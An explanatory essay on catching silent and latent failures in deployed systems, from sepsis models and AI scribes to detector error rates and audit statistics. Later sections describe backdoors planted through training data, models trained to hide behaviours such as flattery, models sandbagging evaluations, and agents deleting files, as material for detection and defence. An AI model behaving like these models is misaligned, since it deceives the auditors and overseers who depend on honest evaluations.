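A comparison group is useful when nobody can tell which outputs were wrong. A hospital could switch on a new tool in half of its wards, chosen at random, and compare how patients fare in the two groups. But detecting small differences requires many patients, and the comparison is no longer possible once every ward has the tool.

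Paired inputs would quickly reveal the bias in the hypothetical careers chatbot that gives women salary figures 5% too low. An investigator comparing real users needed about 126 of them because their jobs and cities also differed. Sending the same profile twice, changing only the sex, removes that variation. If the chatbot's answers to an identical question have a standard deviation of £1,000, fewer than ten pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a £2,000 gap. Paired inputs would not have revealed the bias in the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because that bias came from using cost as a measure of need.

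Planted errors test the people and programs that are supposed to catch real ones. Suppose an auditor adds 50 false statements to notes for invented patients, and reviewers catch 30 of them, or 60%. If the same reviewers find 12 genuine errors in real notes, those notes probably contain about 20, of which the reviewers missed about eight. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the genuine ones.

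### How often to check

As standard practice, safety engineers test equipment for hidden failures at regular intervals. An emergency valve that has jammed open, for example, looks the same as a working one until somebody needs to close it.

Let λ be the failure rate per month and T the number of months between complete checks. When λT is small, it is roughly the chance that a failure starts between one check and the next. A failure can start at any point in the interval, so on average it goes undiscovered for half of it. The average share of time that the system spends in an undiscovered failure is therefore:

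λT × ½ = λT/2

With λ = 0.02 and a check every six months, the share is 6%. Monthly checks reduce it to 1%.

More frequent checks don't help find failures that the check can't detect. Suppose failures occur at a rate of 0.02 a month and the check can detect only 80% of them. The other 20% occur at a rate of 0.004 a month and stay hidden for the three years the system is in use. They add about 0.004 × 36 / 2, or 7 percentage points, to the average probability that the system has a hidden failure at any given time.

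| Time between checks | Complete check | Check that can see 80% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6% | About 12% |
| One month | 1% | About 8% |

Once the checks are monthly, the company gains far more from a better check than from a more frequent one.

The formula also assumes that failures start at random times. But AI products often start failing when the developer changes something, as Claude Code did in spring 2026, so checking right after each change is more useful than checking on a fixed date.

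### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patients' records at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

The 2021 validation measured the model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the validation found 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or two thirds, even though it raised alerts in 18% of the stays.

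The model's use of antibiotic prescriptions was one reason for the gap, and University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives another. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. The researchers used a definition closer to that of American health agencies and discarded any score that came after a clinician had acted. Of the patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

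A hospital can't rely on another hospital's audit. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies, with a combined cohort of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old version ran silently on the same patients, so the researchers could compare the two.

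| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest of the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis, at a setting that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version is clearly better, but staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study found the first version's failures, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it.

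The newer audit can also miss failures. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If the clinicians and the model both missed a case, the audit recorded the lack of an alert as correct. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the audit would then count the alert as correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that this effect was small.

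The audit also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score that early. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases there.

### Medical notes without recordings

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The recording is the obvious ground truth for checking the note, but the companies and hospitals that use scribes often delete it.

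*Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported on an AI scribe from Nabla that used Whisper, an OpenAI transcription model that sometimes invents text. Researchers found 187 cases of invented text in more than 13,000 clear audio snippets and judged nearly 40% of them harmful or concerning. In one transcript, Whisper made up a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

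Nabla estimated that doctors had used its scribe for seven million visits. The company erased the original audio for "data safety reasons", so nobody could compare the transcripts with what people had said. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that errors can't be caught without the original to check against.

Nabla required doctors to edit and approve each note, and official guidance relies on the same safeguard. But a doctor without the recording has to check a fluent draft against memory at the end of a visit, often with another patient waiting. *Regulating the drafting fiction* argues that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, weakens this safeguard further. Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch this way, because there is no false sentence to notice.

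Some organisations keep the recordings temporarily. UCLA Health keeps them for 14 days and Microsoft's scribe for up to 90, according to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* To cover every note, audits have to be at least that frequent. A hospital that deletes recordings after 14 days and audits once a month can check only about half of its notes.

IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a second-hand summary of a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, reports that most American institutions delete the transcript once the note is final, mainly because a patient's lawyers could use it in a malpractice case. If so, they delete transcripts partly because the transcripts could reveal errors, and not only to protect privacy.

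Auditors can stage consultations when recordings of real ones are missing. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests in which 20 AI scribes approved by the province each processed two simulated conversations. Nine invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details, according to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*.

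Will Falk, a consultant in Toronto, objected that the tests covered tools from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). The first objection is fair, and two conversations per product are also too few to estimate an error rate. The second is weaker because the tests did not measure how many of these errors a busy doctor would have caught.

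Staged recordings also let auditors compare AI scribes with people. UW Medicine (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same five recorded visits. An auditor needs the clinicians' notes to tell whether a scribe leaves out more than a person would.

For real visits, *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* recommends that vendors build scribes that can be audited, with time stamps, speaker labels and published error rates. Vendors have no common standard for handling the audio and transcripts.

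### A drug monitor that raised no alarm

Many hospitals use software to detect staff who steal drugs. It compares the drugs that electronic cabinets dispense with the doses in patients' records and flags discrepancies. If the software stops working properly, the hospital sees fewer alarms, as it would if nobody were stealing.

CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes such a case from state disciplinary records. In March 2025 a nurse anaesthetist at Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, began taking fentanyl left over from operations. He took it once or twice a week at first and daily by June. The hospital's AI monitoring product, Sentri7 from Wolters Kluwer, failed to flag the missing drugs.

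Colleagues noticed around 30 June that he was slurring his words and swaying, and he failed a drug test. The hospital audited his dispensing records only after this. The audit found about five occasions when Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs, and other inconsistencies that the software should have flagged.

The evidence had been in the hospital's records for up to four months. Random re-checking might have found it, but not reliably. Checking a random tenth of the surgical records by hand would have given the hospital about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five occasions, and checking a quarter would have given it a 76% chance.

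Nobody has established why the software failed. The state nursing board wrote that Sentri7 was in an "initial learning phase" at the hospital. A Wolters Kluwer executive, speaking generally, said the software has no such phase because the company trains it on nine to 12 months of past data when a hospital adopts it. Another specialist suspected user error. Jacob Smith, who runs drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, thinks such software is less effective in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently.

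An earlier study, from 2022, tested Sentri7 on two years of data from ten hospitals. The software identified all 22 nurses who were known to have stolen drugs, in some cases more than a year before people had. The study's lead author worked for the company that then owned the software. Because hospitals had already caught all 22 nurses by other means, the test could not show how well the software detects thefts that nobody has caught.

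The Wolters Kluwer executive also said that every hospital has had drug thefts and probably has some now. If she is right, a hospital that goes for months without an alarm has reason to suspect its software. It could test the software each month by adding an invented discrepancy to a set of test records, some of them in the format that operating rooms use.

Other hospitals had little chance of learning from the case. American hospitals don't have to report malfunctions in this kind of software, and the public found out only because Tennessee released the nursing board's order in a routine batch. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, has since opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Hospitals can now report a monitor that has stopped working, but only if they notice the failure.

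### AI reviewers and false alarms

People can't read millions of conversations, so developers use software to search them. Sidhu and colleagues describe a layered system in which fast filters screen inputs and outputs as they occur, slower classifiers examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for failures that the filters can't detect. However, people still have to check what the system flags.

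Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful interactions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A company runs it on a million interactions, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| **Not flagged** | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the 10,890 alarms are correct. The detector rarely flags a harmless interaction, but there are 999 harmless interactions for every harmful one. Checking the alarms at two minutes each would take 363 hours.

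The detector is still worth having, because staff who reviewed 10,890 random interactions instead would find about 11 harmful ones rather than 900. The company could also make the detector stricter. If that cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and the catch rate to 70% (both figures are invented), there would be 1,699 alarms, 41% of them correct, but the detector would miss 300 harmful interactions instead of 100.

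It is much harder to find out how many failures the detector misses. A reviewer who read 10,000 random unflagged interactions would expect to find only one of the 100 missed failures. A company may therefore know its detector's false alarm rate precisely but have only a vague idea of the share of failures it catches.

How well AI models review other models' work depends on the task and on what information they have. At best, the code reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested let through nearly half of the wrong solutions. Yang and colleagues' detector, which could check against a full record of the agents' work, did much better.

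The reviewer's ability relative to the model it reviews also matters. Potts and Sudhof used labelling models that were more capable than the older models they reviewed, and they acknowledge that this gap would be hard to reproduce when monitoring frontier models in real time. A company that has just released its most capable model may have no stronger model to review it with.

### Estimating what two reviews missed

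Two imperfect reviews can give an estimate of how much both of them missed. Suppose two reviewers search the same logs independently. One finds 40 failures, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 40, which suggests that the second reviewer catches about half of all failures. If 50 is half, there are 100 in total:

estimated total = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

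Together the reviewers found 70 different failures, so about 30 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next. Because the lists are so short, chance alone could easily make the estimate wrong by about 20 in either direction.

The method assumes that the two reviewers find failures independently. In practice, some failures are easier for everyone to find than others, so the lists overlap more than they would if the assumption held. If the overlap were 25 instead of 20, the estimate would fall to 80.

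Failures that neither reviewer can detect distort the estimate most. Suppose both reviewers have only the finished notes from a medical scribe, and there are another 60 failures in which the scribe left out a symptom the patient mentioned. Neither reviewer can detect these without the recording, so their lists don't change and the estimate stays at 100, although the true total is 160. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers specialise in different kinds of failure and their lists hardly overlap.

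Two AI reviewers are particularly likely to miss the same failures, because developers train models on much of the same material. Their setup can make this worse. Potts and Sudhof's two labelling models compared their answers on 1,000 conversations and refined their rules to agree more often, and in the final method both worked from the same summaries. That is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it would make their lists useless for this calculation. A better pair would be an AI model that reads the logs and a person who checks what happened to the users afterwards.

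### The privacy cost of keeping logs

Most of these methods require records, and the most useful records are often the most private. To check an AI scribe, for example, an auditor has to listen to recordings of patients talking to their doctors. An intruder can also copy any log that a company keeps for its auditors.

Removing names gives only partial protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that re-identify people in anonymised data. Some people would rather not be recorded at all. Burke and Schellmann describe a California legislator, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who refused to let her child's health network share audio of an appointment with technology companies. If many patients refuse, the remaining recordings may no longer be representative.

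Measuring a failure rate takes far less data than companies collect. Nabla could have kept recordings of a random one in 1,000 of its seven million visits, with the patients' consent, and deleted the rest. If 1% of the notes contained an invented statement, those 7,000 recordings would have been enough to estimate the rate at between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

But a sample doesn't help the other patients. If a scribe lists an allergy that a patient doesn't have, and their recording is among the 99.9% outside the sample, the patient can't prove what they said. Patients usually can't access the recording even while it exists. They can ask to make their own, but they have to ask before the appointment, when nothing has gone wrong yet.

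## Which latent failures can be caught by noticing harm

Until something triggers a latent failure, there is no harm to complain about and no wrong output for an auditor to find. Developers test products before release to look for such failures, but the tests are tiny compared with real use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

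### Rare triggers

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on 10,000 questions and finds no failures. If the chatbot fails on a share p of all questions, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so this is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. At a million questions a day, that bound allows about 300 failures a day, though the true rate may be zero.

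A single flaw can be far rarer than that. Suppose its trigger comes up once in 100 million uses. The 10,000 tests had a one in 10,000 chance of including it. At a million uses a day, the flaw does harm about every 100 days. If the noticing probability is 1%, the first report that reaches someone able to act takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years, and the developer will have replaced the chatbot long before then.

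Both calculations assume that the test questions resemble real ones, that the developer recognises every failure in the tests, and that each use has the same small, independent chance of going wrong. The 27-year figure also depends on the number of uses and the reporting rate staying constant. But real triggers often come in clusters. For example, a flaw in how a system handles 29 February would affect all its users on the same day, and somebody would probably notice.

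Users report a flaw sooner in a more popular product. At a billion uses a day, the same flaw causes harm ten times a day, and the first report comes after about ten days. But an average of 100 harmful events still occur before that report.

Developers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close a model came to failing. For each test query, Jones and colleagues calculate the probability that the model will give a particular harmful answer, even if it gave a harmless one in the test. The highest of these probabilities rises with the number of queries, regularly enough to forecast.

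| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one produces the harmful answer | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The measured chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast reduces it by a third again at each later step, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The real method fits this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

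When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of many problems. However, someone has to specify the harmful answer in advance, so the method can't forecast kinds of failure nobody has thought of. It would probably also miss a trigger that makes failure certain but has no effect on similar queries, because none of the test queries would show a raised probability.

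### Sorting latent failures

Whether an organisation can reasonably wait for harm to reveal a latent failure depends on how often the failure occurs, whether people would readily notice the harm, and whether anyone could then undo the damage.

| How often it fires | Would people readily notice? | Can the damage be undone? | Example | Would noticing harm catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Yes | Yes | A delivery firm's chatbot swears at customers | Yes, after a few complaints |
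| Often | Yes | No | A coding agent deletes files that have no backup | Yes, but the first victims never get their files back |
| Often | No | Yes | A travel company's chatbot gives the wrong deadline for refunds | Late, if at all; an audit could find it, and the company could then repay customers |
| Often | No | No | An AI scribe omits symptoms, and some patients get treatment too late | Unlikely; the hospital has to check notes against recordings |
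| Rarely | Yes | Yes | An expenses program pays £10,000 for a 10,000-yen lunch | Yes, after one or two payments |
| Rarely | Yes | No | An agent at a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and kills people | Only after the first disaster; the plant has to limit what the agent can do |
| Rarely | No | Yes | The expenses program overpays an occasional Canadian claim by £45 | Probably not, but the total loss is small |
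| Rarely | No | No | An attacker uses a hidden flaw to copy customer records | Unlikely; the company has to limit access beforehand |

Whether damage can be undone can depend on how soon someone notices it. Suppose an agent corrupts a few customer records every day, and the company keeps each backup for 30 days. Staff who notice within a month can restore everything, but after 60 days even the oldest backup contains a month of corrupted records. Backups can also fail silently, as they did for 60 days in Wei Wu's home-built assistant.

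An organisation can sort its uses of AI by what would happen if the system went wrong in each one, even though nobody can assign an undiscovered flaw to one of these rows. A company that uses the same model to draft advertisements and to delete old accounts can wait for complaints about the advertisements, but it needs safeguards on the deletions before the first mistake.

### Flaws planted through training data

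Someone who can tamper with a model's training data can plant a deliberate flaw called a backdoor. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The attacker decides when to use the trigger, so average waiting times mean little, and a long record without complaints may mean only that the attacker has not used it yet. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), earlier work by Anthropic showed that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

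Auditors can look for hidden behaviour before it does any harm. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works, using 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or making up citations about AI safety, and then trained to be less likely to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

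The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue. Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the suspect. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for the hardest type.

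The investigator reliably found behaviours that appeared in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. It rarely found a model's habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, because the model treated everyone else normally. One tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator something to test. With this tool, the investigator found the habit in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

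These success rates are a rough guide. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones would probably outperform. But it was told that each model had something to find, which a real auditor would not know. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that emerge by accident.

Several newer methods examine the model more directly. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a second model, which they assume is clean, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the second model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and rank these by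 how much the models' internal activity differs. Prompts related to the trigger tend to rank near the top, even if none contains the trigger itself.

The researchers tested the method on eight models with planted triggers and scored each ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect. The method scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The test slightly favored the method because the researchers made sure the pool included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for a trigger on a popular subject but less so for an arbitrary string of characters.

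*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that another method worked on all seven AuditBench models in its main test. The researchers had screened 13 models and dropped six that did not display their hidden behaviour clearly enough. This made the experiment cleaner, but the result does not show how well the method would find a behaviour that appears only faintly or occasionally.

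Microsoft's scanner relies on models memorising the data used to plant a backdoor. It extracts fragments of this data and searches them for likely triggers. Microsoft reports few false alarms on its test models, but says the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for such memorised data in one of their own models and found only weak evidence of it.

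The scanner and the comparison with a clean model require access to the suspect model's internals. A company that queries a model on a supplier's servers doesn't have that access, so it has to rely on the supplier's checks.

### Reliable in small things first

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give a reason to expect organisations to find many failures before those failures do serious damage. They argue that an AI system has to "demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts" long before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owner will shut it down and redesign it, and would never put such a robot in charge of a factory.

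Narayanan and Kapoor were answering the fear that a powerful AI might take a command disastrously literally, and their argument is strong for visible failures. DPD disabled part of its chatbot's service within days of the viral complaint. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, largely because companies had to show that the cars were safe enough in gradually harder conditions. Cruise, which deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques.

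Trying an AI system in minor uses first catches far fewer silent failures than noticeable ones. In an invented example, 100 organisations each try a different AI system in a minor role, and give it important work if nobody complains. Complaints expose nine of the ten noticeable flaws and none of the silent ones.

| | Systems in the trial | Systems given important work |
|---|---|---|
| No serious flaw | 80 | 80 |
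| A flaw that users would notice | 10 | 1 |
| A flaw that users would not notice | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 91 |

The trial removes almost all the noticeable flaws, but the share of systems with a silent flaw rises from 10% to 11%. The organisations may also be less careful afterwards, because they have seen each system work for months without a complaint.

To catch silent flaws, the organisations would have to check enough outputs against ground truth during the trial. If they check 3,000 random outputs and find no failures, they can reasonably claim that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for restaurant recommendations, but not for drug doses.

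The minor use also has to include the conditions that matter in the important one. A model that summarises staff meetings for a year will probably never encounter a rare drug interaction, so even perfect summaries provide little evidence about whether it is suitable for prescribing. The system also has to stay the same, because if the developer updates the model after the trial, some of the evidence no longer applies.

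Organisations sometimes skip the trial. Narayanan and Kapoor use Epic's sepsis tool to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, but hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool before an outside audit exposed its failures. The early signs for agents are also discouraging. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter were making at least moderate use of agents, but only one in five said it had a mature system for governing them.

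Narayanan and Kapoor also consider a system that behaves well until it has enough power to do harm. They regard this as an engineering problem, partly because defenders can examine the system's internals. AuditBench offers a limited test of that advantage. On the easiest models, tools that used the models' internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, they lowered it by 3.8 percentage points. Methods that compare models or extract memorised data look more promising. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the advantage depends on how much developers invest in such techniques.

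### Limiting harm that nobody notices

Some measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend work even if nobody finds the flaw. One is least privilege, a computer security rule that gives each program or person only the access a task requires. The order page with the hidden flaw could run with permission to read only the logged-in customer's records. The flaw would still be there, but an intruder would get one customer's orders instead of everyone's.

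The owner could also limit the speed of a theft. If the database released at most 100 records an hour, copying 100,000 records would take about six weeks, long enough for a monthly audit to find the intruder. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it crosses a set threshold. Regulators introduced new circuit breakers for share trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part.

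Backups and reversible actions help less with silent harm, because somebody has to notice the damage before restoring the data. If an agent's deletions take effect only after 90 days, its users have 90 days to notice a mistake before the files are gone.

Independent checks can catch errors before anyone is harmed. If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If half of each check's misses are errors that neither can detect, about 5% get past both. A company that uses one AI model to write code and a similar model to review it may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

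Using several suppliers limits how far a single flaw can spread. Narayanan and Kapoor compare relying on one model to the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Suppose each medical AI product has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If 100 hospitals use the same product, all of them have a 1% chance of being affected together. If 20 hospitals use each of five products, the chance that at least 20 hospitals have a flaw rises to about 5%, but there is almost no chance that all 100 do.

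The average number of affected hospitals is one in both cases, so variety makes the worst case less likely without reducing the average harm. It also lets investigators compare hospitals to see whether patients do worse at those with a particular product. Both benefits shrink if the products share a flaw. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, for example, all tended to distort readers' impressions of writers in the same direction.

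These limits work best on actions such as reading records, spending money or opening valves. They help little against bad advice. A careers chatbot that gives women salary figures 5% too low needs only permission to answer questions, so no cap on its actions would prevent the loss.

A person could also approve every decision, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works in most cases. The reviewer either slows the system so much that less careful competitors win, or starts approving everything without checking.

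### Speed and irreversible harm

Relying on noticing harm is hardest to defend when damage is fast or permanent. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly leads to others and leaves little time to intervene. Jackson expects AI agents to make this worse because they act quickly and companies are adding them to systems that are already complex. He lists incidents in which agents have wiped companies' code or leaked sensitive information.

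If an agent wrongly issues 100 refunds a minute and staff take half an hour to notice and stop it, it will have made 3,000 mistaken payments. Faster detection helps, but a limit of 50 refunds an hour would have kept the number to 50, even if staff were no quicker. Jackson concludes from such risks that companies and countries should invest more in resilience, and that those who manage accidents well may overtake rivals who adopted AI first.

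The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI can pose risks its own developers don't know about, and that this justifies governments restricting what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan respond to him in their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They concede that attackers, unlike businesses, don't have to adopt AI slowly, so gradual adoption offers no protection against them. They also accept that earlier transitions were painful. In the early years of the internet, for example, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

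But they think restrictions on powerful models would gain only a few months, because openly available models are not far behind the best ones. They would use that time to better protect schools, hospitals, power grids and other poorly defended organisations. They also object that the restrictions would fall on companies whose products have many legitimate uses, rather than on the attackers.

Thompson's side has a good point about irreversible harm. An organisation can rely on learning from failures only if the first failure is tolerable. If an agent's mistake could kill thousands of people, a strategy that begins only after people have been harmed is inadequate, even if it would prevent a second disaster.

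Restrictions on release have a similar weakness if regulators use tests to decide which models are dangerous. Like the developer, a regulator who sees 10,000 clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. The tests may also miss deliberate concealment. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) asked expert auditors to identify models trained to underperform in evaluations. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly, then two of five with more access. A ban on every model above a certain size would avoid this problem but would also block models with no serious flaw.

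A gradual release reduces the damage while the developer looks for problems. If only 1% of users get the chatbot at first, the highest number of daily failures consistent with the tests falls from 300 to three. But the flaw that occurs once in 100 million uses would occur only about once in 27 years, so the developer would almost certainly see nothing wrong and release the chatbot to everyone.

At the chemical plant, a pressure relief valve that the agent can't override is a more dependable safeguard. It opens when the pressure gets too high, whether or not anyone knew the agent had a flaw.
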